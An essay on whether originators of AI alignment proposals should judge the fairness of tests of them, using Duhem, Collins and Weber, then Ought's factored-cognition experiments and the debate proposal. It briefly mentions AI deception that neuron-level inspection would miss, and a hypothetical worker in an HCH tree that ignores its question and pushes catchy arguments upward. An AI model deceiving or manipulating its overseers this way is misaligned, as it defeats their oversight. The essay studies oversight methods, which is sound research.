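# Should the originators of an AI alignment proposal judge whether a test of it is fair?

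## What a fair test is, and what originators might know about it

In an invented case, a researcher named Ruth proposes a way for people to supervise an AI system on work they cannot fully check. The system must list the places where an answer is most likely to be wrong before anyone accepts it. Another team tests the method by asking a language model to add such a list to its answers to 200 legal questions. Law students catch no more errors with the lists than without them. Ruth replies that the team used the wrong version because they only asked for the weak points in the prompt. Her method calls for training the system to find them, with a reward for each real one, though her paper mentions the training in one sentence.

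Ruth may be right, and she may also be protecting her idea. Someone has to decide whether the result counts against the method or only against the team's version of it, and in a small field everyone often asks Ruth.

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers or users intend. An alignment proposal is a stated method or plan for doing this, and its originator is the person who conceived it or wrote its founding text, not someone who later supported or tested it. Many proposals belong to scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot fully check themselves. These proposals are usually meant for systems more capable than any that exist when the proposals are written, or for tasks whose correct answers nobody knows. Researchers cannot test a system that does not exist, or tell whether supervision worked if nobody knows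 the correct answers, so they use stand-ins. People play the part of the AI, a weaker model takes the place of a stronger one, or the experimenters choose questions whose answers they know and withhold those answers from the participants.

Each such substitution may make what is tested differ from what was proposed. The fidelity of a test is how closely the two match. A test is fair if its failure would count against the proposal itself, not just against how someone carried it out.

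Few alignment researchers have explicitly argued about who should judge whether a test is fair, so a reader has to infer their views from what they said and did about particular tests. Philosophers and sociologists of science have debated the general problem at length, mostly using cases from physics.

### Why a failed test does not refute a proposal by itself

The French physicist Pierre Duhem held that a physicist can never test a hypothesis in isolation (*Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter in the 1954 English translation of his main philosophical book). To derive a prediction from a hypothesis H, the experimenter has to combine it with other assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ, about the instruments, the materials and the rest of the theory. If the prediction fails, it follows only that at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

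Duhem's example comes from optics. F. E. Neumann held that the vibration in polarised light runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. O. Wiener reasoned that, if so, light and dark bands should appear where two particular beams met. He set up the beams, saw no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that anyone who measures brightness by average potential energy instead can accept both Neumann's claim and Wiener's result. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must guess where an illness lies from symptoms of the whole body, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and look at each wheel.

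Duhem thought physics was especially vulnerable to this problem because physicists rely on parts of their own theory to build and read their instruments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all claims to knowledge. It certainly applies to Ruth's case. The team assumed that the students read the lists, that the questions were neither too easy nor too hard, that law is a reasonable sample of the work the method is for, and that a prompt does roughly what training would do. Ruth denies the last assumption. If a second team trains the model and also fails, she could deny another assumption without contradicting herself.

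Duhem thought that "good sense" ends such disputes. At some point the case for one side becomes so plain that the other gives up, although it could go on without contradicting itself. Stump (2011), in *The Scientist as Impartial Judge*, shows how much this demands of the judge. Duhem held that mathematical and experimental skill were not enough, and that the critic of a hypothesis also had to be "an impartial and faithful judge", free of vanity and envy. Stump answers the objection that good sense is too vague a basis for science by arguing that a judgement can be rational without following a rule. Even if that is so, the outcome on Duhem's account depends on the judge's character and position, and an originator's position makes it hard to be impartial.

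Whether a proposal is sound and whether a test of it was fair are separate matters, and they combine in four ways.

| | Fair test | Unfair test |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposal | Usually passes; a failure is bad luck | Often fails because of the set-up, and the field may drop a good idea |
| Unsound proposal | Usually fails, and the failure is informative | Fails without teaching much, or passes because the set-up was too easy |

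If Ruth's objection is correct, her case belongs in the right-hand column, but that doesn't settle which row it belongs in. An originator can be right that a test was unfair and still have a proposal that does not work. The bottom right-hand cell also includes undeserved passes, which originators have little reason to complain about.

Whoever decides whether a test was fair largely decides what conclusion to draw from it, as some made-up figures show. Suppose a sound proposal fails a fair test 10 per cent of the time and an unsound one fails it 90 per cent of the time, while in an unfair test the two rates are 80 and 90 per cent. Someone who starts at even odds and then sees a failure should put the chance that the proposal is sound at 10 per cent if the test was fair, and at 47 per cent if it was unfair.

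### Advising, objecting and ruling

"Letting the originator judge" can mean several things. Ruth might advise the team, reading their plan and telling them that the model needs training. She might object, criticising the study in public once it is out and leaving other people to decide how much weight to give her criticism. Or she might rule, in which case the field treats her decision on whether the study counts as final.

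Advice takes some of the testers' time and risks letting the originator steer them towards an easy test. The team can check an objection, unlike a ruling, by training the model and running the study again. Most of the arguments for involving originators support letting them advise and object, while the arguments against apply mainly to letting them rule.

It also matters when Ruth judges the test. If she reads the plan beforehand and calls it adequate, she has committed herself, and if she calls it inadequate, the team can still change it. Once the results are in, she knows which verdict would save her method. That knowledge could bias her, but the problem arises even if she is perfectly honest. Suppose Ruth is 95 per cent sure that her method is sound, a sceptic is 5 per cent sure, and both think before the study that the test is as likely to be fair as unfair. With the failure rates given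 above, a negative result should leave Ruth 85 per cent confident that the test was unfair, and the sceptic 51 per cent confident. Neither has reasoned badly. They agreed about the test before the data came in, and they disagree about it afterwards because they started with different opinions of the method.

Judging fairness in advance avoids this, but counting only advance verdicts would be too strict, because some faults appear only when a study runs. If the team's logs show that most of the students never opened the lists, that is a good objection however late it comes, and anyone can confirm it without looking at the scores. A late objection based only on the disappointing result is much weaker.

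### What an originator may know

Founding texts in alignment are often short and speculative, and they leave out a good deal. The originator knows which features of the method are essential, which are incidental, and what problem it was meant to solve. She is therefore well placed to spot a weakened version of it before a team spends a year on it, as Ruth could have done with one email to the team about the training.

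Originators may also have tacit knowledge, which they use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. The best evidence that such knowledge matters comes from *The TEA Set* (1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins followed the spread of a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired someone from one. Years later, in Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave an example of what the papers left out. A builder who worked from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance was too high and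 the laser did not work. Visitors to a laboratory with a working laser saw the capacitor mounted on a frame close to the electrode and copied that.

A tester who followed the published description exactly could therefore have built a laser that didn't work and reported, in good faith, that the design was a failure. Ruth's complaint would have been justified if made about that test.

In the same study, though, the laboratories that passed on the design did not fully understand it. One developer told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. For one model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found those electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed them roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium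 banister rail, and both lasers worked. If asked, the source laboratory might well have said that a laser made with banister rail was not a faithful copy. People can know how to make a device work without knowing why it works, and judging whether a copy is faithful requires some knowledge of why.

In a later case, other scientists had to depend on an originator's word. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an exceptionally long time once set vibrating, with a quality factor (Q), the measure of this, as high as 4 × 10⁸. According to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), nobody outside Moscow had got above about 5 × 10⁷ by early 1999, and some Western physicists had begun to doubt the claim. A group in Glasgow exchanged visits with the Russians in 1998 but still did not measure a high Q. They then worked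 alone on a crystal their Russian visitor had left them, trying twenty ways of suspending it over three weeks, and reached only about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he replied that he had checked the Moscow notebooks and that this crystal was not as good as he had said.

The Glasgow group accepted this explanation because they had watched the originator work and trusted him, though on paper it looks like a very convenient excuse. In June 1999, after another visit and another week of effort, they measured a Q above 10⁸. A member of the group then repeated the result at Stanford, on an American-grown crystal, without any Russians present.

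Collins explains why their trust was reasonable. Nearly every mistake in this experiment lowers the reading, because energy can leak out of the crystal in many ways but can hardly get in unnoticed. A failure was therefore weak evidence and a success strong evidence. Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, where errors can easily produce a false success, the same run of events would have come close to a disproof. How much benefit of the doubt to give an originator after a failure therefore depends on whether errors in that kind of experiment tend to hide a real effect or produce a false one. Errors can do either in an alignment study, where poor instructions can hide a real benefit, and a leaked answer or a set of easy questions can create a false one.

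### What an originator stands to lose

A method that carries someone's name is part of that person's reputation, and may also be the basis of a research group or a grant. Duhem quotes the physiologist Claude Bernard's warning that people with too much faith in their own ideas observe badly, because they look for confirmation and neglect what does not fit. Similarly, developers' own studies of social programmes tend to report larger effects than other people's studies do. Bernard added that people who set out to destroy a rival's theory observe just as badly. Outside testers can also have a stake in the result, so taking the verdict away from Ruth does not guarantee a neutral judge.

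Another danger is that the definition of the proposal changes in response to results. If Ruth's paper says little about training and she later says that "the real method includes training", she may be reporting what she always meant, or she may have come to believe it after reading the results. She may not be able to tell which. After several rounds, the proposal consists of whatever nobody has yet tested. Tacit knowledge makes the problem worse, because it is hard for an outsider to contest an appeal to understanding that nobody has written down.

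In a large science, other people can overrule an originator who goes wrong in these ways, because they have their own laboratories and the skill to tell that the excuse does not hold. Often only a handful of people have worked seriously on an alignment proposal, and many of them are the originator's colleagues or students. Some may adopt her verdict and disregard what they saw themselves.

### Weber's gravitational waves

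Physicists have had a public dispute of this kind, in which the originator never gave way. General relativity predicts gravitational waves, very faint disturbances of gravity that spread out from violent events in space. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland built the first working detector for them, a large aluminium bar in a vacuum with sensors to pick up tiny vibrations. In 1969 he reported detecting waves several times a day. *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010) reports that this rate was about a thousand times what calculations from general relativity allowed. Six other experiments looked for the waves and found none, but Weber objected to all six experiments.

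Collins made this episode his main example of what he called the experimenter's regress. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of seminar notes by Feiten, sets out Collins's chapter step by step. To learn whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists must build a good detector and look. To learn whether a detector is good, they must see whether it gives the correct result. But the correct result depends on whether the waves are there, which is the point in dispute. This circle does no harm with a familiar device such as a laser, because everyone knows what a working one does. When the phenomenon is new, physicists can't settle whether an experiment was competent separately from whether the phenomenon exists.

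Collins interviewed physicists in the field between 1972 and 1975 and asked how they told good experiments from bad. They mentioned the experimenter's personality, the prestige of his university, whether he worked in industry, and his nationality. Collins inferred that no scientific criterion was available to them. Feiten points out that this does not follow, because people may rely on gossip even when better criteria exist.

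Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of physics, argues that better criteria did exist and that physicists applied them. According to Franklin, Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. Weber processed his signal with a nonlinear procedure and his critics preferred a linear one, so they also ran his procedure on their own data, and still found nothing. They calibrated their detectors by feeding in pulses of known energy, which the detectors registered. Weber's own apparatus did not register such pulses, and neither did the critics' detectors when they used his procedure. Weber had meanwhile admitted to a programming error that produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had reported coincidences between recordings that turned out to be four hours apart. By 1975 nearly all physicists in the field had rejected his claim.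 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) calls this a reasoned judgement, but its account follows Franklin's almost word for word, so it adds little independent support.

Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, had already answered the point about calibration. A test pulse is evidence about a detector only if it acts on the bar as a gravitational wave would. The critics used an electrostatic push at one end of the bar, whereas a wave would act on the whole bar, and Weber could have held out longer if he had rejected the comparison. Collins also complains that Franklin misreads him, since he never said that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. He still gives a social explanation of how the affair ended. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) describes the negative results as ambivalent in themselves, because each could have meant either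 that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. In Collins's account, the physicist Richard Garwin published a forthright rejection, which seemed to prompt others to do the same.

The two accounts are closer than the quarrel suggests. Collins is right that no check compelled Weber to give up his findings, which he defended until his death in 2000. Franklin's argument requires only that each of Weber's explanations led to something other people could try, and that they tried it. Weber suggested, for instance, that a bar might store energy and release it when a weak wave passed, which would make detectors more sensitive than anyone supposed. Franklin reports that Ronald Drever's group fed pulses too faint to register into their own detector for two months, to see whether any such effect would make them detectable. None became detectable. Later Weber proposed that the waves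 came in longer pulses than his critics assumed, clearly changing the definition after the results were in. Drever had already looked for long pulses and found none.

Weber did advise, in effect, since his critics built on his design and borrowed his analysis, and he objected for decades. But he could not rule on whether the tests were fair, because half a dozen groups could build a detector without him. His objections did not always get an answer. One of the main charges against him was that his signal depended on where he set the threshold for counting an event. In 1976 he published evidence that it did not, and by Franklin's account nobody replied. Franklin thinks the only way to check this might have been for another physicist to reanalyse Weber's own data.

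Ruth's dispute could use something like a calibration pulse. The team could plant known errors in the model's answers, give the students a perfect list of them, and see whether the students caught more errors. If they did not, the set-up could not have detected a working method, and her complaint would be valid whatever her motives. If they did, she could no longer say that the study was too insensitive to find an effect, and the argument would narrow to whether training produces better lists than a prompt does. She could still object, as Collins says Weber could have, that planted errors are unlike the errors of a far more capable system. Nobody can yet compare the two, because the systems that the method concerns have not been built.

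## Factored cognition and the relay experiments

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, proposed a scalable oversight method called iterated amplification. Nobody has built the systems it is meant for, but researchers can use people to test the assumption it rests on, that many small pieces of work can add up to the solution of a hard problem. One group tried this in 2018 with volunteer programmers, who solved few of the problems. In January 2020 Ought, a research organisation that Christiano helped to fund, reported mixed results from a different kind of test. Alignment researchers were still arguing in 2022 about whether these results counted against the proposal.

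### How iterated amplification is supposed to work

Developers can train a model to imitate what a person does in ten minutes because they can collect many samples of people working for that long, which isn't feasible for ten years of work. Such a model might be about as trustworthy as the people it imitates, but it could do no more than they could in ten minutes. Christiano's method is meant to make this model, A₀, more capable without making it less trustworthy.

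1. A person, H, receives a question that is too hard to answer in ten minutes. H splits it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of A₀, and combines the answers. This step is amplification.
2. The developers train a new model, A₁, to give the answers that H and the copies gave together. This step is distillation.
3. H then works with copies of A₁, the developers train A₂ on the results, and the cycle continues.

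In symbols, Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)). If H always asks two subquestions, A₁ stands in for a person with two assistants, and A₂ for a person with two assistants who each have two of their own. Aₙ stands in for a tree with 2ⁿ workers on its lowest level. After 100 rounds, that level would have about 10³⁰ workers, though each round of training is likely to lose something.

Christiano calls the ideal version of this tree HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a short time to answer a question and may pass subquestions to other people in the same position, who may do the same without limit. Christiano's stated goal was to start with weak agents that have no harmful aims, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He did not argue that a system made of harmless parts must be harmless. Some of his readers say the first model must be aligned, while others ask only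 that it be cheap to run and honest, meaning that it spends all its effort on the question it is given.

The tree has to stay trustworthy and also be good at solving problems. *Factored Cognition*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, defines the term as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Each task should make sense to someone who doesn't know what the whole is about, so a person could help with a physics problem without knowing it was physics.

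Some problems are hard to split up this way. Suppose someone asks whether a 300-page contract is safe to sign, and each worker checks one clause. If clause 12 is harmful only in combination with clause 240, somebody has to think of asking about the pair, although no worker has read both. If such problems are common and better questions can't solve them, systems built by amplification will be weaker than systems trained in riskier ways, and developers will have a strong incentive to choose the riskier ones.

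### Ten minutes each

Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, had the idea for the relay experiment. Ben Goldhaber led it, with input from Owain Evans and the staff of Ought. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems that checks answers automatically. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In the relay, each player worked for ten minutes, using a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, then handed over to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work.

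The players started 40 problems and solved four. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five players. The longest chain, of 41 players, made a lot of progress on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers but never got the right answer, probably because one line of code recorded the first digit of a number wrongly. The mistake was still there when the last player finished. Another problem counts as unsolved although the players' answer was out by only 10⁻⁸. On a problem called Prize Strings, however, players quickly built on each other's work and got the answer.

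The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, or about an hour excluding the 41-player chain. One person working alone might have needed that long, and the experimenters expected the relay to be substantially slower. Many of the unsolved problems therefore ran out of players before the method had much chance of solving them.

One player later said that he sometimes spent his whole turn reading a ten-page document with no clear next step. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest. This was factored cognition working as intended, but it depended on an earlier player having found a good way to split the problem.

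A reader asked Goldhaber what the experiment had taught him about factored cognition, and he replied that there wasn't much to conclude. If the groups had found the problems easy, the researchers might have held competitions for the best strategies. But the groups found them hard, and he could not tell whether the cause was the choice of problems, the make-up of the groups, the software or something else, which is the kind of difficulty Duhem described. Goldhaber and Evans called the study exploratory and concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone. They added that the relay would matter less if factored cognition turned out to need a tree, in which people solve separate subproblems independently, instead of a chain.

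Their reservation is reasonable, because the relay was more like a project changing hands every ten minutes than like delegation. A worker in HCH hands out questions and gets answers back, but each relay player inherited the whole problem along with everyone's notes, and got nothing back.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought's own experiments were closer to Christiano's tree. Christiano sat on Ought's board and had given it a grant. That grant and $525,000 from the foundation Open Philanthropy were meant to let Ought hire up to three people. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, acknowledged that its early experiments were small and used people who already knew what amplification was for. He said that longer experiments with paid contractors would follow.

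Participants in the study that Ought published in January 2020 judged answers instead of finding them. One expert, a member of Ought's staff, read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert chose quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was, given the evidence shown. In debate, a related method in which two AI systems argue opposite answers, the judge usually sees the whole exchange.

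At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step did. The researchers compared arguments at three depths. At depth 0 the judges saw only the claim, at depth 1 they saw quotations for and against it, and at depth 2 there were subclaims between the claim and the quotations. The researchers collected 2,722 judgements on claims about 51 reviews, enough to fully analyse 49 of the reviews.

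| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Someone who rejected every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time. The arguments did help the judges, and at depth 2 the method accepted only one false claim, the kind of error Ought most wanted to avoid. But it also rejected more than half of the true ones. The results at depths 1 and 2 differed by a couple of reviews, and Ought did not claim that the difference was significant.

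The researchers also saw the data before choosing the rules for passing a step. The best rule for depth 2 in effect let the most sceptical judge decide, because a step failed if that judge put the probability of its conclusion below about 23 per cent. Accuracy fell to 59 per cent under a rule that required the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates to be above 50 per cent, and to 55 per cent under one that required the median estimate to exceed 75 per cent. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

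Some of the mistakes look like the contract problem. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults, but the words also fit teenagers. The meaning was clear from the whole review, but the clues were scattered through it and no short quotation could replace them. A true claim can be hard to support for the same reason. For example, a review may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. The researchers thought that some wrongly rejected claims of this kind showed a fundamental limitation of small trees. They expected larger trees to help, and proposed better instructions and rebuttals for other errors, but they had tried none of these remedies and said they couldn't be confident in them.

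Ought acknowledged other weaknesses in the experiment. The people who wrote the claims worked for Ought, knew the experiment's purpose and had instructions to choose claims that suited depth-2 arguments. Some judges saw several steps of the same argument, and the instructions to judges changed slightly during the experiment. For a future version, Ought recommended settling more of the design before collecting data.

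Neither experiment closely matches the proposal, and they depart from it in different places.

| | HCH | Relay | Argument study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find an answer | Find an answer | Judge a proposed answer |
| Structure | Tree of any depth | Single chain | Tree of depth two at most |
| What each worker sees | One subquestion | The whole problem and all the notes | One step of an argument |
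| Who divides the problem | The workers | The workers | Staff who had read the whole text |
| Workers | Copies of one person or model | Different people | Different people |

The row about who divides the problem matters most. HCH needs workers who can split up a question without seeing all the material beneath it. In the argument study, people who knew the full text did the splitting, so even a perfect score would not have tested that part of the idea. Both studies also left out distillation, the step in which a model learns to imitate the group.

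### Wentworth's objection

In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the relay had failed just as anyone who had worked in an ordinary company should have expected. He warned that he was stating his intuitions uncharitably and that his considered opinions were usually kinder.

Wentworth described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that companies have every incentive to divide intellectual work well but mostly do it badly because coordination is difficult. A business owner who knows what she wants and a lawyer who knows contract law will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who is also a lawyer. One relay player had told him that the notes were mostly useless. People spent their turns catching up and repeated one another's work, until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone.

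Wentworth said this basically matched the official account, but it matches only in part. Goldhaber and Evans also described problems on which players built on earlier work, and the player who wrote his own account had seen both kinds. Still, if one gifted player working alone produced most of the solutions, the four successes are not evidence that dividing the problems worked.

Several people supported Wentworth from their own experience, including one who had spent years on teams that designed hardware. He wrote that ten people could design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explained things to each other and ended up with overlapping pictures of the whole. Replacing them with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project. The best solution to a laser problem might be to change an algorithm, and somebody had to know enough about both to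 notice.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, doubted that evidence about companies applies to HCH. Economists attribute many of the inefficiencies of organisations to their members wanting different things, but copies of one person would largely share the same aims, and there would be no shortage of them. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people sincerely worked towards the same goal and still had a lot of trouble coordinating. He also described a danger that could arise without bad intentions. A worker deep in the tree ignores the assigned question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to hear some argument. If the argument is catchy, each level passes it up whether or not it is true, and in a vast tree the catchiest of a huge number of such messages would reach the top.

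Wentworth's argument allows that factored cognition sometimes works. When someone pointed out that start-ups with more employees tend to sell for more, he replied that assembly lines already prove that people can divide some problems. He said the question is whether the work of aligning AI contains even one subproblem that people can't divide without missing something crucial.

No ordinary success could meet that demanding standard. Wentworth said that two papers on dividing tasks, both included in a popular introductory course in AI safety, got acceptable results by picking easy tasks and fixing the divisions in advance. He may well be right about those papers, but he was explaining an unwelcome result as the product of an unfair test, which is what people suspect originators of doing.

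### A failure that people had expected

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was more hopeful about the approach, replied that he too had predicted the relay result. He posted a copy of a comment he had written on Facebook before anyone played and bolded the passages that matched the result. Outsiders probably couldn't see the original comment, but Wentworth congratulated him on the prediction.

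The forecast is less clear-cut than either of them suggested. In its most pessimistic part, Shah expected one hard puzzle to take more than 50 times as long by relay as it would take him alone. That meant more than 250 hours, or 1,500 players with ten minutes each. The entire relay used less than a fifth of that time. His estimate also took no account of clever strategies that players might develop. For a 45-minute problem, about the length of those in the experiment, he was uncertain but thought a relay was "much more doable". He also thought it plausible that a fifth player would ignore the first four and work out the answer alone, which is close to what Wentworth's informant reported. Shah foresaw the difficulty of handing over and the lone solver, but he did not clearly foresee a success rate of one in ten.

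He also said he would have been significantly more optimistic if each player had had 30 minutes, even with harder problems. He looked for an earlier statement of this view and found none, so the remark is an explanation he gave after the result. Others can still use it to decide what to try next.

A result that everyone expected can still be evidence, and its strength depends on how much more likely it was if the idea is wrong than if it is right. Suppose someone gives factored cognition even odds, and thinks a relay like this one would go this badly 98 per cent of the time if the idea is wrong and 90 per cent of the time if it is right. The failure should lower their confidence in the idea only to 48 per cent. If they had thought a sound idea would do this badly just 40 per cent of the time, their confidence should fall to 29 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why Wentworth's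 confidence that the relay would go badly doesn't make the result more damaging. If Shah, who thought better of the idea, also expected a poor result, the relay could do little to settle their disagreement.

Shah and Wentworth would have made different predictions about other experiments. Shah argued that identical workers who shared a goal, and had time to learn and adapt a common protocol, would do far better than a typical organisation. He added that developers would have to work out the protocol only once, because every worker would be the same model. Wentworth agreed with that, but said that if so much depended on the protocol, people ought to be testing it with human participants already, and he credited Ought with doing roughly that. Shah's point about the tree's enormous size did not persuade him, because larger bureaucracies seem to have worse problems.

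Ought may never have intended its experiments to be capable of refuting factored cognition. An alignment researcher discussing them elsewhere said Ought chose tasks where a success would help make the case for safety, not tasks where a failure would show that factored cognition does not work. He gave the example of asking people who had not read a textbook to solve its hardest exercise with limited time each. He did not expect a small group to manage that without additional tricks, and didn't think Ought expected it either. This can be a sensible way to explore, because a surprising success would teach a lot, just as a high reading did in the sapphire experiments. But such an experiment is not a fair test by the definition used here, and its supporters can hardly treat a run of failures as a sign that the question is still wide open.

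A fairer version of the relay was feasible. Goldhaber compared the game to returning to a project after a week away, and a reader asked whether he would compare splitting work between people with one person splitting it across different days. A programmer could work on a problem in ten-minute turns a week apart, with only written notes in between. If programmers did as badly as the relay teams, that would suggest the short turns were the problem, while a much better result would suggest it was the handover between strangers. This test would also be closer to HCH, whose workers are copies of one another, although a real person would remember something from the week before. Shah doubted that copies would solve everything. He wrote that if one copy of him knew the answer to a hard puzzle, it would still find it difficult to explain to a copy that didn't.

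For the argument study, Ought came closer to stating a condition for failure. It said that accuracy should improve as trees get deeper, and that a depth-5 tree should reliably settle more claims than a depth-2 tree. If larger trees had brought no improvement across several well-run studies, that would have counted against the idea and not just against one design. A reader looked for the next report in the series, couldn't find one, and asked publicly what had happened and what it implied for factored cognition.

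In a reply to Wentworth, jungofthewon wrote that people could trade real-world examples for and against factored cognition in an "endless and uninteresting game" (*All of jungofthewon's Comments + Replies*). The commenter asked how researchers could take account of new results more effectively, and what preregistration, or publishing predictions and methods before collecting data, would look like in alignment. Wentworth replied that everyday experience supplies far more evidence than experiments do, and with far fewer resources.

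The commenter's account profile describes its owner as Ought's chief operating officer, and *Jungwon Byun*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, names Byun as a co-founder of Ought. She also co-wrote the argument study with five others. She had therefore helped to run one of the tests, and more than two years later she was asking how to do what its authors had recommended for next time.

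### What Christiano said and did

Christiano mainly funded and advised Ought's work, and he neither devised nor led the relay. In a 2019 appeal to support Ought, he wrote that human experts were often a useful analogy for powerful AI systems, and that his best guess about how to solve alignment could literally involve training AI systems to replace the people in Ought's experiments. He wanted the experiments to work well at scale before AI systems were capable enough to take part in them. He expected to learn enough along the way to revise his scheme substantially or "totally reject it".

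Because he wrote this before Ought published its results, he could not easily have dismissed a bad result by saying that people were the wrong stand-ins for AI, though he could still have said that the trees were too small or the judges badly instructed. But he did not say what result would lead him to reject the scheme, and many disappointing early results would be compatible with it "working well at scale."

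Wentworth recalls speaking to Christiano that summer about HCH and an Ought experiment that had not yet taken place. He asked what Christiano would do when the experiments inevitably failed, and by Wentworth's account Christiano answered, in effect, that he would go back to more foundational research. The relay had ended the previous November, so they must have been discussing a different experiment, although Wentworth recounts the conversation straight after the relay as if the two were connected. Perhaps they meant the work that Ought published in January 2020. If so, Wentworth's prediction of complete failure was too strong, because the judges in that study did better than chance, though only slightly and not reliably.

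Wentworth wrote that by 2022 Christiano had basically moved on to foundational work, and gave him credit for it. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to understand what happens inside trained models. ARC published an essay warning that checking a model neuron by neuron, on the grounds that a single artificial neuron cannot deceive anyone, would miss deception because it depends on how the parts interact. That argument is about inspecting models, not delegating questions. Christiano's change of direction fits what Wentworth remembers him saying, but he could also have made it for reasons that had little to do with Ought's results.

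Ought, meanwhile, kept working on factored cognition in another form. By August 2022 it was using language models to divide up work in Elicit, a research assistant with about 10,000 monthly users that later became a separate company. For example, to find out whether a medical study was double-blind, the system could have a model check whether a paragraph mentions a placebo. Copies of a language model are closer to the workers in HCH than volunteers are, since they are identical and can start each task with no memory of the others. But people already know how to divide a task like this, and Wentworth had never denied that such tasks exist.

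In both experiments, the people who ran the test were sympathetic to the idea and interpreted the results the most cautiously. Christiano understood the proposal better than they did and could have said which of their departures from it mattered. Some of that understanding may never have reached them. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, someone asked which important ideas in alignment still lacked a public write-up, and Christiano described a "big gap" in what he had written up himself.

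## Debate and the reading-comprehension tests

Christiano also helped originate debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at New York University (NYU) tested it three times, with people debating questions about short stories. Debate did not help the judges in the first two tests, but it did in the third. After the first test, Christiano wrote that he expected longer debates to succeed and that a failure would be significant evidence.

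### The game and its central claim

Developers often train AI systems by having people reward good answers, which works only if people can recognise a good answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then working at OpenAI, wanted a method for questions where people can't, and proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them said the most useful true things, and that system wins while the other loses. The developers train the systems by having them debate each other repeatedly, the way programs learned to play Go at a superhuman level. After training, users can take the opening answer without holding a debate, because the system should have learned to give answers it can defend.

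The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge couldn't compare every destination, but can follow one line of argument until one side has nothing left to say. The judge's opinion may change with each statement, so a judge who stopped after the two opening answers would choose Bali without hearing about the passport.

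### Why a weak judge might be enough

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, H, that has to finish in polynomial time, which means roughly that longer questions don't make it hopelessly slow. Working alone on a question q, such a judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If an AI system supplies a solution and H only has to check it, the judge can handle a larger class, NP. In a debate of two statements, Alice says x, Bob replies y, and Alice can win if

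there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Alice needs a statement that no possible reply can defeat. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition, which lets the same judge settle harder problems. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect players can lead the judge to the right answer on every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, including some that might take it an impossibly long time.

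Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, with 97 in the lower half and 75 in the upper half. If Alice claims 173, at least one of her figures for the halves must be false, and Bob points to it. She then splits that half in two, and again at least one of her figures must be false. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, they would need only 100 rounds, although nobody could check all those numbers one by one.

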